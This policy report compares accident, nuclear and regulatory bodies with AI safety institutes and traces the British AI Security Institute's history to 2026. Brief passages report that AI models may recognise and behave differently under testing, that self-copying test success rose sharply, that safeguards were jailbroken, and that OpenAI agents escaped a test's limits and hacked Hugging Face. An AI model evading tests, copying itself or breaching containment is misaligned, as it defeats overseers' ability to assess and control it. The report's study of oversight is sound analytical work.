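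### How an accident board without enforcement powers gets results

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot write safety rules, ground an aircraft or fine an airline. Congress created it in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation. Its first 185 staff came from an older aviation agency, according to State Aviation Journal's *National Transportation Safety Board Marks 50 Years of Saving Lives*.

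The department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulated aviation and had a legal duty to promote it. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Windsor, Ontario, but the crew landed safely. The board recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor. The head of the FAA accepted the manufacturer's informal promise to fix the doors instead of ordering the work. In March 1974 the door of another DC-10 blew off near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

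Congress passed the Independent Safety Board Act later that year, and the NTSB left the department on April 1, 1975. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* explains that Congress thought the investigators had to be entirely separate from the department because accidents may reveal faults in its rules and oversight. The FAA kept its duty to promote aviation until 1996.

The NTSB still cannot force the FAA to do anything. It has other ways of getting results:

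1. It can compel evidence. Investigators can take charge of wreckage, inspect records and issue subpoenas, so they don't need an airline's goodwill to learn what happened.
2. It publishes its findings along with much of the evidence, so that journalists, families and Congress can see what it recommended and to whom.
3. The transportation secretary must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days, with reasons for any refusal.
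4. It grades the answers, keeps unresolved recommendations open and for many years promoted the most important ones in a "Most Wanted" list.

Manufacturers and airlines also lend specialists to help establish the facts, but the board does the analysis alone. This gives a small agency expertise it could not afford to employ. In its fortieth year the NTSB (2007) had fewer than 400 employees and more than 2,000 accidents a year to investigate. But a company may steer the technical work away from its own mistakes.

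By August 2024 the board had issued more than 15,500 recommendations and closed over 12,700 of them. Recipients had implemented 82% of the closed ones, which is impressive for a body without enforcement powers. But that rate leaves out recommendations that are still open, and implemented ones make up only about two-thirds of all those issued. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives rates between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. Rates this steady are probably running totals, which would hide a bad year.

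The percentage also gives a small change to a chart the same weight as an expensive redesign, and doesn't reflect how long either took. Around 1970, the board began pressing for automatic train control, which can stop a train before a collision. Railways finished installing it on the required lines in December 2020, after Congress had made it compulsory. Some recommendations would have been adopted anyway, since a company that has just had a crash has its own reasons to fix the cause.

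Even so, the NTSB's record is encouraging for an AI body that can only advise, though that record depends partly on conditions that AISI lacks. The NTSB has a statutory right to evidence and to a reply, and the regulator that receives many of its recommendations can make them binding. The NTSB is still not fully protected from the president, who dismissed its vice-chair in May 2025.

### France puts its experts inside the regulator

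France kept its nuclear experts apart from its regulator for more than two decades. The Institute for Radiological Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN), with about 1,700 staff, did research and assessed reactors. The Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN), with about 500, made the decisions. IRSN's reactor safety experts had belonged to the French atomic energy commission, which develops nuclear technology, until the government separated them from it in 2002.

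In February 2023 the government announced that it would merge most of IRSN into ASN. IRSN's staff went on strike, and the National Assembly voted in March to keep the two bodies separate. The government later introduced a new bill, which became law in May 2024. The merged Authority for Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection (ASNR) began work on 1 January 2025 with a little over 2,000 staff. Some of IRSN's work on defence and on radiation badges for workers went elsewhere.

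The government wanted to build at least six new reactors and run the old ones longer, and it expected a single authority to handle the extra work faster. The two existing organisations had to agree on questions, exchange drafts and maintain overlapping expertise. Supporters added that one authority would speak more clearly in an emergency and could offer specialists a wider range of careers. They also pointed to the United States and Japan, whose regulators employ their own experts.

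Supporters of moving IRSN's experts into ASN argued that it would give the experts more legal protection from ministers. IRSN was a public institute supervised by several ministries, while ASN was an independent authority whose commissioners served fixed terms.

Opponents, who included IRSN's unions and many scientists, replied that the old system worked and that nobody had shown it caused delays. IRSN published its opinions, so anyone could see when ASN departed from them. In a merged authority, a manager expecting a difficult decision might ask for a softer assessment without outsiders ever knowing. Opponents also feared that experts would leave and that urgent licensing work would crowd out long-term research. They suspected that the government's real aim was to make approvals easier.

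Parliament addressed some of these objections. The merged authority must distinguish the people who assess a case from those who prepare the decision, and must publish the results of its assessments. This is roughly what the Red Book recommended for American agencies in 1983. However, publication protects experts best when it comes before the decision, because the decision-makers then have to explain in public any difference between their decision and the assessment. If the assessment and the decision are published together, staff have time to settle their disagreements in private.

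The merger is less than two years old, and a safety review of a series of reactors can take longer than that. Merging also slows work at first, as staff change managers, contracts and computer systems, so a slow first year would be weak evidence about the design. A more useful measure would be how often ASNR's commissioners publicly depart from their experts' advice, compared with the rate before 2025. A sharp fall could mean better cooperation or experts speaking up less, so someone would also need to ask the staff in confidence.

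### Which separations mattered

The case histories best support separating the safety body from the organisation that promotes the technology. In the US, the AEC took money from safety research to pay for its favourite reactor and hid awkward results. In Japan, NISA's ministry had a stake in the plants that NISA should have upgraded. Regulation became stricter after each split, but in both countries much of the improvement followed a major accident, which would have changed a combined agency too.

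There is also a selection problem, because we know about the failings of the AEC and NISA from investigations prompted by scandals and accidents. The FAA had a duty to promote aviation until 1996, and flying became far safer during those decades. Airlines lose customers after a crash, so promoting aviation and making it safe often required the same things. The two goals conflict more when accidents are rare and mostly hurt people who aren't customers, as with nuclear power and probably the most serious risks from AI.

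Most AI institutes sit in or under a ministry for science, commerce or industry, so these cases are directly relevant to them. A complete split may not be necessary. In the AEC's case, it might have been enough to give the regulatory staff the right to publish test results and a research budget that the developers could not take.

Separation from the regulated companies matters at least as much, but a legislature can't achieve it by reorganising agencies. The NRC after 1975 and Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission were both outside the organisations promoting nuclear power, but still depended on companies for information. It helped that the NRC put its own inspectors at plants, did its own research and analysed operating data across the whole industry, though this was expensive. The equivalent for an AI body would be its own computing power, staff who can work inside a developer's offices, and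 access to records of how models behave after release.

The evidence for separating experts from enforcers is much weaker than the evidence for separating safety from promotion. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had its own research office since 1975, Japan merged its technical organisation into the regulator after Fukushima, and France had a respected system that kept the experts and the regulator separate. None of these histories shows that the choice made reactors safer or more dangerous. Separation probably matters less than whether the experts can publish.

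Accident investigation is a special case, because a regulator may have contributed to the accident. The FAA could not credibly have investigated its own informal deal over the DC-10's doors. A government could therefore reasonably put AI testing inside a regulator but give incident investigation to a separate body. If a small country cannot afford a second organisation, it could instead appoint an independent panel after each serious incident, with access to the regulator's files.

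### How far reactors and aircraft resemble AI models

These industries differ from AI in ways that affect what a safety body can do.

| | Nuclear reactors | Airliners | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between major new designs | Often decades | Often a decade or more | Months |
| Where the product is | A fixed site | A registered fleet | Data centres, or any suitable computer if the developer releases the model's weights |
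| Evidence from failures | Few severe accidents, many minor faults | Thousands of accidents, with wreckage and flight recorders | Test results, user reports and logs that developers hold |
| How well outsiders understand it | Good on the physics, weaker on rare chains of events | Good | Poor, and developers' own understanding is incomplete |

The speed of change is the clearest difference. Japan's reviews took years, which is tolerable for a reactor that will run for 40 or 60 years, but a review that long would outlast several generations of AI models. An AI regulator would have to approve a developer's methods and safeguards in advance and check each new model quickly, or it would block either every model or none. But a developer can correct a model on its own servers in hours, while an airline may need months to modify a fleet. If the developer has released the weights, however, nobody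 can recall every copy.

Manufacturers know more about their products than regulators do in aviation too, so AI differs only in degree. Aviation regulators have relied on manufacturers' engineers for decades, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. During development Boeing made a flight control system considerably more powerful, and some of the FAA's engineers did not know this when the agency certified the aircraft. The system contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The FAA had full legal powers and was regulating a mature technology. An AI institute with a week of voluntary access is in a far weaker position, and should at least require developers to report any significant change to a model after testing.

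Nuclear power offers a closer comparison on rare disasters. Before 1979, American experts had concentrated on the risk of a large pipe breaking, but the accident at Three Mile Island began with a small valve. A large official study had estimated the risk of a severe accident and presented it as very small. In January 1979, two months before the accident, the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary after critics argued that it left out many paths to disaster. AI evaluators face the same difficulty because they mostly test for dangers that somebody has already imagined.

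AI adds a further problem because some models can recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently, unlike a reactor under inspection. People also search for ways round a model's safeguards, so a test result can become out of date even if the model stays the same. The closest parallel in nuclear regulation is protection against sabotage, where inspectors have to assume an intelligent opponent.

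The lessons about institutions apply to AI better than the technical procedures do. A minister who has promised investment will dislike an alarming report whether it concerns a reactor or a language model, and a company will usually know more than its inspector. The NTSB's approach is harder to copy because an AI incident leaves no wreckage and the developer may routinely delete the relevant logs. An AI investigator would need a law requiring developers to keep those logs for a set period and hand them over after an incident.

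## Statistical studies: how legal form affects an agency's survival and independence

Statistical studies of hundreds of agencies have tested whether agencies created by law last longer and whether politicians leave them alone. Most of these studies cover American federal agencies or West European regulators.

### How often governments end agencies

Political scientists long assumed that government agencies almost never disappear. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman examined 421 American agencies and found that only 27 had disappeared. But he included only agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so he missed any that were created and closed between those years.

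Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, listed 426 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of that period, 251 of them had ended (59%, although the paper prints 62%). An agency counted as ended if the government abolished it, or if its name, location and functions all changed. A new name alone did not count, so the American AI institute would not count as ended because of its renamings alone. Libgober (2020) considers such definitions the main difficulty in the debate about agency survival, since the same staff may carry on the same work in a new legal entity. Yesilkagit (2021), in *Termination, aggregation, or replacement?*, treated abolition, merger and replacement as separate risks.

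Lewis found that political turnover was one of the main causes of termination. Two of the terminated agencies did work similar to an AI institute's. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics angered members of Congress, partly with its forecasts of cotton prices, and the Eisenhower administration abolished it. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science and technology from 1972 until a new Republican majority closed it in 1995. According to Carpenter and Lewis's *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), the party's leaders said the closure would save money, but many Republicans resented the office's expansion into subjects outside its original charter, such as health care. Independence from the president did not protect the office, because it belonged to Congress.

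### A hazard rate, worked through

A hazard rate is the chance that an agency ends in a given year, if it has lasted until then. Lewis's main analysis covers 251 terminations in 6,477 agency-years (an agency-year is one agency existing for one year), so the average hazard was about 3.9% a year.

Lewis estimated that statutory agencies faced about half the hazard of those that the executive had created. A president from a different party than the one in office at the founding raised the hazard by about 67%. These estimates can be turned into rough yearly risks:

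1. Suppose statutory and executive agencies each account for half of the agency-years. If the executive hazard is *h*, the average is 0.75*h*. Setting this equal to 3.9% makes *h* about 5.2%, and the statutory hazard 2.6%.
2. A president from the other party was in office in about 46% of the agency-years. Dividing each hazard by 0.54 + 0.46 × 1.67, or 1.31, gives the risk under a friendly president.
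3. Multiplying that by 1.67 gives the risk under an unfriendly one.

| | Yearly hazard, friendly president | Yearly hazard, unfriendly president | Chance of ending in a four-year term, friendly | Chance of ending in a four-year term, unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive creation | 4.0% | 6.6% | 15% | 24% |
| Statutory agency | 2.0% | 3.3% | 8% | 13% |

By these figures, a statutory agency under an unfriendly president is slightly safer than one created by executive action under a friendly president. Most agencies created by executive action still survive an unfriendly president's term. Lewis estimates that the hazard of termination more than triples if control of both Congress and the presidency passes from one party to the other.

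Carpenter and Lewis found that an agency's risk of being closed rises at first and then falls, peaking about five years after it starts, whereas the table assumes the same risk at every age. They attribute the rise and fall to politicians waiting to see how an agency behaves, because closing one is expensive and hard to undo. The British and American AI institutes date from November 2023, so they will be five years old in November 2028, the month of the next American presidential election.

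British ministers seem to behave similarly. Between 1989 and 2012, they tended to close executive agencies, which are partly separate units of ministries, if an earlier minister had created them. Agencies that missed performance targets were no more likely to be closed, so good work may not protect an institute whose patron has left office.

### Which protections go with a longer life

Two years later, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) used nearly the same data to separate the effect of a statute from the effects of other protections. The table converts the published coefficients into effects on an agency's typical lifetime, with the other features held constant.

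| Feature | Share of agencies | Typical lifetime multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 42% | 1.6 |
| Fixed terms for its leaders | 14% | 1.5 |
| Limits on how many leaders may come from one party | 5% | 3.2 |
| Outside normal White House budget review | 9% | 4.1 |

The larger multipliers are very uncertain because few agencies had those features. The multiplier for budget review could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11. The evidence on fixed terms is the weakest of the four. Being run by a board or commission roughly halved an agency's typical lifetime, so a board does not seem to protect an agency unless its members also have fixed terms or the parties must share the seats.

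In this analysis, a statute raised the chance of surviving 15 years by 10 to 15 percentage points. The hazards in the worked example imply about 22 points. One likely reason is that statutory agencies often have the other protections too, which the earlier study did not count separately.

The American estimates also come from a period when presidents mostly respected these protections. AEI's *The Sad Myth of Independent Agencies*, an opinion piece from a think tank, describes an order by President Trump telling the heads of independent agencies to align their priorities with the administration's. It argues that the order merely formalised existing practice. Since the Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026, a fixed term does much less to stop a president from dismissing an agency's head. The multiplier for fixed terms may therefore be too high for a body founded now.

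### Whether the statute is the cause

Statutory agencies might last longer because they had more political support from the start. Howell and Lewis (2002), in *Agencies by Presidential Design*, give good reason to suspect this. Of the 425 agencies they studied from 1946 to 1995, the executive branch created 245 without a new statute. Presidents did this more often when Congress was too divided to legislate easily. Moving from a fairly united Congress to a fairly divided one raised the probability that a new agency was created by the executive branch in this way by 10% or 18%, depending on how they measured division.

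Howell and Lewis report average lifespans of 17.6 years for agencies created by legislation, 12.1 for those created by a department's order and 8.8 for those created by a president's executive order. These averages understate full lifespans because they include agencies that still existed when the study ended. Many of the agencies created by order never had enough support for a bill to pass. That alone could have shortened their lives, so a statute would not necessarily have made them last longer.

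Agencies created by executive or departmental order were also easier to control. None of the 215 had leaders with fixed terms, while about a third of the statutory agencies did.

Lewis tried to isolate the effect of a statute by controlling for an agency's function and for whether different parties held the presidency and Congress when it was founded. The advantage of a statute remained. But Lewis had no direct measure of how strongly an agency's users and allies supported it, which is probably the most important thing to control for.

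Creating an agency early by executive action can also build the support that a later statute needs. In 1960 two Democrats in Congress introduced a bill to study a Peace Corps, which would send American volunteers to poor countries, but Republicans dismissed it as a "juvenile experiment". After taking office, President Kennedy created the Peace Corps by executive order. By the time Congress took up a statute, the agency had 362 staff in Washington and 600 volunteers in eight countries, and Howell and Lewis think Congress had little choice but to keep funding it. An AI institute has fewer natural supporters than a volunteer programme, unless companies come to value its tests.

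### Measuring formal independence

An agency can survive for decades and still do whatever ministers want. The standard measure of how well the law protects an agency from ministers' control is Fabrizio Gilardi's index. *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi 2005) applied it to 106 regulators in 17 West European countries.

The index has five parts, each worth a fifth of the total:

- the position of the agency's head, including the length of the term and the rules on appointment and dismissal
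- the same rules for its management board
- its relationship with government and parliament, including who can overturn its decisions
- its control over its budget, organisation and staff
- its regulatory powers

Each legal rule gets a score between 0 and 1. For example, a term of over eight years for the agency's head scores 1, and a five-year term scores 0.6. Gilardi averaged the scores within each part and then averaged the parts. The mean score was 0.41 and the highest was 0.83. About a fifth of cases scored 0 because a ministry regulated the sector directly.

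Regulators of telecoms and electricity scored about twice as high for independence on average as those responsible for medicines, food safety and the environment. Gilardi attributes this to credible commitment, meaning that governments want investors to trust that the rules will not change once a power station is built. Governments have less reason of this kind to give up control of safety regulation. Regulators were also more independent in countries where governments had a moderate risk of losing office to opponents, which fits the idea that politicians insulate agencies from their successors.

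After examining 175 agencies worldwide, Hanretty and Koop objected in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* that indices of this kind, among other faults, use arbitrary weights and score some answers that have no clear order. For example, appointment by parliament does not obviously make an agency's head more independent than appointment by the cabinet. They also treated an agency's powers as separate from its independence, which matters for a body that only tests.

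### How far the law predicts practice

In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) tested whether formal independence leads to actual independence at 87 West European regulators. Nobody can observe political pressure directly on that scale, so they collected the career dates of 321 chief executives. A regulator counted as less independent if its chief executives changed often or tended to change within six months of a new government. In Greece, for example, the government elected in March 2004 replaced the whole board of the financial markets regulator.

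Formal independence predicted actual independence, but modestly. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence went with a rise of about 0.2 on the study's scale of actual independence, which had a standard deviation of 0.82. The strength of the country's rule of law had more than twice as large an effect. Moving from the lowest formal score in the sample to the highest would close only about half of the gap in actual independence between the Greek and German financial regulators.

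The result also depends on the statistical model. Before any adjustment, the correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03. One reason may be that countries differ in how many political actors, such as coalition partners, must agree to any change. Gilardi found that countries with many such actors give their regulators less legal protection, while Hanretty and Koop found that regulators there are more independent in practice. Together, these patterns would hide a real effect of the law in the raw figures. When Hanretty and Koop counted departures within nine or 12 months of a new government instead of six, the effect of formal independence was no longer statistically significant.

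The larger problem for an AI body is that the study uses turnover to measure independence. A head who gives ministers whatever they want may stay for years and so appear independent. Hanretty and Koop checked the long-serving chief executives in their sample and found little sign of this. However, a minister could also leave the head of an AI institute in place but delay an awkward report, and turnover data would not show the delay.

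### An illustrative score for the British and American institutes

Gilardi's index can give a rough idea of how little legal protection the two institutes have. The scores below are illustrative, not published ratings. Neither institute has a statute, and both sit under a ministry or department, so each would score 0 under Gilardi's rule for ministries. The table also shows a more generous score that treats them as separate agencies, and the score of an imaginary advisory body with a strong founding law.

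| Part of the index | Strict score | Generous score | Advisory body with a strong statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| Management board | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Government and parliament | 0 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Budget, organisation and staff | 0 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Regulatory powers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0.11 | 0.65 |

The generous score assumes that ministers choose the head, that no specific rule covers dismissal (0.33 on one of six items), and that the institute shares control of its organisation and hiring with its department (0.5 on two of four items). It also includes a full point for having no formal duty to report to the legislature. That is an odd thing to reward in a body not created by law, and Hanretty and Koop dropped the item from their own measure because it fitted badly with the others.

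The imaginary statute gives the head and board members non-renewable six-year terms. Government and parliament appoint them jointly, nobody can dismiss them over policy, and they must be independent and hold no other government post. The law declares the body independent, requires it to report annually, for information only, and prevents anyone from overturning its findings. The government funds the body, auditors check the budget, and the body controls its own organisation and hiring.

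This body would score well above the European average of 0.41 even with no regulatory powers. Legislators who want an independent tester can therefore set one up before deciding whether it should also regulate. But the gain in practice might be modest. If a rise of about 0.6 had the effect that Hanretty and Koop estimated on their somewhat different scale, it would close less than a third of the gap between the Greek and German financial regulators.

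The index also leaves out independence from developers, which could still withdraw voluntary access from a tester with a perfect score.

### Central banks and the question of better results

Independence is worth having only if it leads to better decisions. Economists have studied this most closely for central banks, because inflation is easy to measure and compare across countries. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no apparent harm to growth or employment.

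Other economists doubted that central bank independence caused low inflation. Adam Posen argued that a powerful financial industry that dislikes inflation may secure both an independent central bank and the policies that keep prices stable. A public that fears inflation could have the same effect. If so, copying such a country's law would achieve little without similar political support.

In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found that in poorer countries a central bank's legal independence did not predict inflation, but frequent changes of governor did. High inflation could itself explain that link, since it may lead a government to dismiss the governor. Hanretty and Koop describe the evidence that independence improves outcomes, most of it from central banking, as inconclusive.

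Some evidence from competition authorities, which police monopolies and mergers, is more encouraging. In 30 OECD countries, the more formally independent authorities did better work, but so did those with more staff and wider powers. A founding law that protects an AI institute from ministers might therefore achieve little if the institute has too few engineers.

### Why the estimates transfer poorly to AI bodies

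No study of this kind covers AI institutes, and Lewis's data exclude purely advisory bodies and research institutions, the agencies most like AI institutes. An advisory body might be more likely to be closed than the agencies in these studies, because closing it wouldn't interrupt any permits or payments, or less likely, because it costs little and gives companies less reason to resent it.

Even with complete data on AI institutes, researchers could not soon learn which legal form prevents disasters. For example, a serious accident might have a 2% yearly chance in a country with a weak institute and a 1% chance in a country with an independent one. Researchers would then need about 4,600 country-years of data, split evenly between the two kinds of country, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Collecting that much data from 11 countries would take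 about 420 years.

Researchers would learn much sooner by studying events that happen often. They could record how long each institute waits for access to a new model, and how long ministers have its reports before publication. Comparing these times for the same institute before and after it gets a statute would remove many of the differences between countries that make the existing studies hard to interpret.

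## The British institute, 2023 to 2026: three years without a statute

AISI has operated for three years without a statute, which makes it the main example of a government founding an AI safety body before passing a law. It hired quickly, gained access to unreleased models and built testing tools that other countries use. But a series of disputes in 2025 and 2026 showed how much it depends on the consent of ministers, developers and the American government.

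### From taskforce to institute

In spring 2023 the British government set up an AI taskforce modelled on its COVID-19 vaccine unit. That May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, in Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak surprised them by raising the risks of AI, and that each agreed to give the government access to new models before release. Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November. Its staff tested Google's Gemini Ultra before the model launched in February 2024, less than a year after the taskforce began. A body set up by statute would probably not have been ready to test models that soon.

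Hiring was an early obstacle. AI companies normally take a recruit from application to first day in about a week, while the civil service usually has to hold a fair and open competition. In 2024 AISI took the problem to the Civil Service Commission, the regulator that enforces this rule and can waive it under an existing act. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the resulting system of "class approvals", which let AISI hire a limited number of people for certain types of role without open competition. In return, AISI put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and reported regularly to the Commission, which publishes the exceptions made for more senior roles. The Commission later raised AISI's limit and offered the system to other organisations.

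So a team inside a ministry got much of the hiring freedom that a founding law might have given it. This freedom is less secure, because the Commission grants such exceptions only for a fixed period and can withdraw them.

AISI can also pay some specialists far more than ordinary officials earn. In June 2026 it advertised for two equal co-leaders. Its advert for the research post, *Chief Research Officer*, listed a salary of £230,000 to £240,000. The other post covered policy, national security and operations, and its advert, *Director AISI*, listed £100,000 to £162,500. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI still pays less than the private sector.

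The institute had a little over 30 technical staff in May 2024. By June 2026 it had more than 100, out of about 200 staff. It started with £100m of public money, and TIME put its budget at around ten times that of the American institute. The British institute now reports funding of £66m a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5bn.

### What the access agreements allow

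Sunak announced in June 2023 that the three companies would give "early or priority access" to their models, but nobody had settled what that meant. Officials first asked for the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model itself. The companies would not consider it. Weights are their most valuable property, and handing them to one government would make it harder to refuse others. Officials then realised that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake.

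Under the compromise that TIME describes, AISI tests models on the companies' own computers. The companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to make testers identify themselves, because a company that could see the questions might adjust its model to pass. AISI's testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, they might ask about a harmless virus, reasoning that a model able to design advanced experiments on it could do the same for a dangerous one.

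This episode is one reason to found the body before legislating. A bill drafted in June 2023 might well have required access to model weights, which the first tests did not need, and left out the rule on logs.

Officials also learned from the negotiations how little leverage they had, and came to believe that keeping the companies friendly mattered more than pressing them for deeper access. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that such a relationship was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". He also thought some experiments could be done only inside the companies, at least with the access AISI had then, and said AISI would ask for model weights again if it needed them.

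AISI's legal position explains this caution. It is part of a government department and has no legal existence of its own. The department recruits its leaders, ministers set its remit, and no statute requires developers to give it access.

### What AISI has found and published

By January 2025 AISI had tested 16 models, at least three before release: Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many of the others may already have been on the market, and testing a released model requires no special permission. By December 2025 the total was over 30, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

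The *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they tested. The effort experts needed to jailbreak a model, or get round its safeguards, differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. On tests of whether a model could copy itself, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

It is harder to say whether AISI has made models safer. AISI claims "concrete safety improvements" in its job adverts, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. But developers have their own reasons to strengthen safeguards, so we can't attribute all of that 40-fold difference to AISI.

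Outsiders can check little of this. In January 2025 TIME found that AISI often disclosed neither its results nor whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. The trends report mostly combines results across models, so customers can't easily use it to compare developers. As the access game predicts, a tester that needs developers to invite it back has a motive to publish this way, but a tester with real security concerns would do the same.

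AISI's other work depends less on developers' goodwill. Several national institutes use its free testing software, Inspect, and its Alignment Project has awarded over £27m to more than 60 research teams. In summer 2026 AISI published evidence that how capable an AI agent appears can depend on how much computing power the test lets it use. A tester with a few days and a small computing allowance may therefore underrate a model.

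### A minister changes the name and the remit

In February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at a security conference in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. The institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Other parts of the department would deal with bias. Kyle had also "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, and had created a team within it to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse.

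The fact-checking charity Full Fact criticised the narrower remit, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025). The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, criticised the British institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* argued that military use of frontier models brings its own security risks.

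Kyle was using a minister's control over the institute's agenda. If an act had listed AISI's functions, dropping one might have required an amendment. Labour had a landslide majority in the Commons, so Kyle would probably have got the amendment, but only after Parliament had debated it.

The decision may also have been right. The Office of Technology Assessment made enemies by branching out, and a small institute can't study everything. Kyle's letter left AISI's methods and conclusions alone. A minister can reasonably choose which questions an institute studies, provided that the scientists decide how to study them and what to conclude.

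### The bill that did not arrive

Before the 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November, Kyle said a bill would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body. The bill would have given the institute more power over developers and more independence from ministers, but the Starmer government shelved it.

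Ministers' answers in Parliament show the position they took instead. Asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems "at the point of use". In October Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered a question about binding regulatory functions by describing the institute's commitment to scientific research. Narayan repeated the point-of-use argument in April 2026 and described AISI's role as building an evidence base.

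Regulation at the point of use suits a hospital's diagnostic software, but it does not cover dangers that belong to no particular sector. This gap became more obvious in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair of the science committee then asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

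The ministers' answers are consistent with the worry that a voluntary institute can take the place of a law. But ministers also had a motive for delay that would have existed without AISI. Britain's economy was struggling, and TIME noted that the government had reason not to antagonise companies that could either expand a growing local industry or pull out of it.

### A release despite known flaws

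On 16 June 2026, peers in the House of Lords asked what happens when AISI finds a fault and the developer goes ahead anyway. AISI had tested two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release. One peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards, including some that might let a user extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had gone ahead with the release regardless. The peer wanted AISI to have a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches.

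The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models but did not take up the request for a new power. The government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies on protecting themselves, and sector regulators would handle the risks in their own fields. By then the American government had used its legal powers to have both models withdrawn.

Nobody in the exchange said whether Anthropic had repaired any of the flaws before launch, which matters for judging its decision. The case for a veto also needs more detail than the peer gave. AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, so a ban on releasing models with known flaws would have kept all of them off the market. An official with the power to delay a launch would need a threshold based on, for example, how serious the harm could be and how much skill and time an attacker would need.

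The issue here was AISI's independence from developers, specifically whether its findings could affect a decision that a developer wanted to make for itself. A statute that gave AISI only separate legal status and a protected budget would have changed nothing. A power to delay could have stopped the release in Britain, but not elsewhere. Parliament could also impose a lighter duty, like the American transportation secretary's duty to answer the accident board's recommendations. If Anthropic had been required to answer each serious finding in writing before launch, the peers would at least have known which flaws remained and why the company thought them acceptable.

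### The 17-day interruption

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a senior official, who said that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had already released its Mythos 5.1 model to a group of American organisations without giving it to AISI.

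The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The usual figure of 17 days is the time between those two newspaper reports. AISI may have been without access for longer, since Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report appeared. Even 17 days is longer than a standard round of AISI's tests. A developer could have launched a model during the gap without any British test.

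This tested AISI's independence from a foreign government, whose influence reached it through the developers. A British statute would probably not have changed the result. A law making testing by AISI a condition of offering a model in Britain would not have applied, because Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. If Parliament had instead put the duty on any developer with an office in Britain, Anthropic would have faced a British legal duty and a contrary American request. If the American government had then turned its request into an order, Anthropic could not have obeyed both governments, and British law alone could not have settled the dispute.

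A statute might still have helped a little in the negotiations. A company can more easily tell the White House that it must obey the law of a country where it operates than that it wants to keep a promise. A formal agreement between the British and American governments would be more useful, such as one letting their institutes test a model at the same time. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety in June 2026, but agreements with other allies can't restore AISI's access to the models it lost, which belong to American companies.

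### A new department, new leaders and an impatient committee

In summer 2026 the government abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the AI Security Institute from the start. A new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took over its policy area, and the minister for AI worked across that department and the Cabinet Office. At the end of November, the institute's website still described the institute as part of the old department.

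The reorganisation affected AISI's independence from ministers, who could change the department around it without an act of Parliament. A statute would have preserved AISI's own duties and legal identity, but it would not have prevented the change, because British laws usually give duties to "the Secretary of State" without naming a department. The new arrangement also matters because a department responsible for business and trade has strong reasons to please AI investors. American and Japanese nuclear regulators had similar trouble when they belonged to organisations that promoted reactors.

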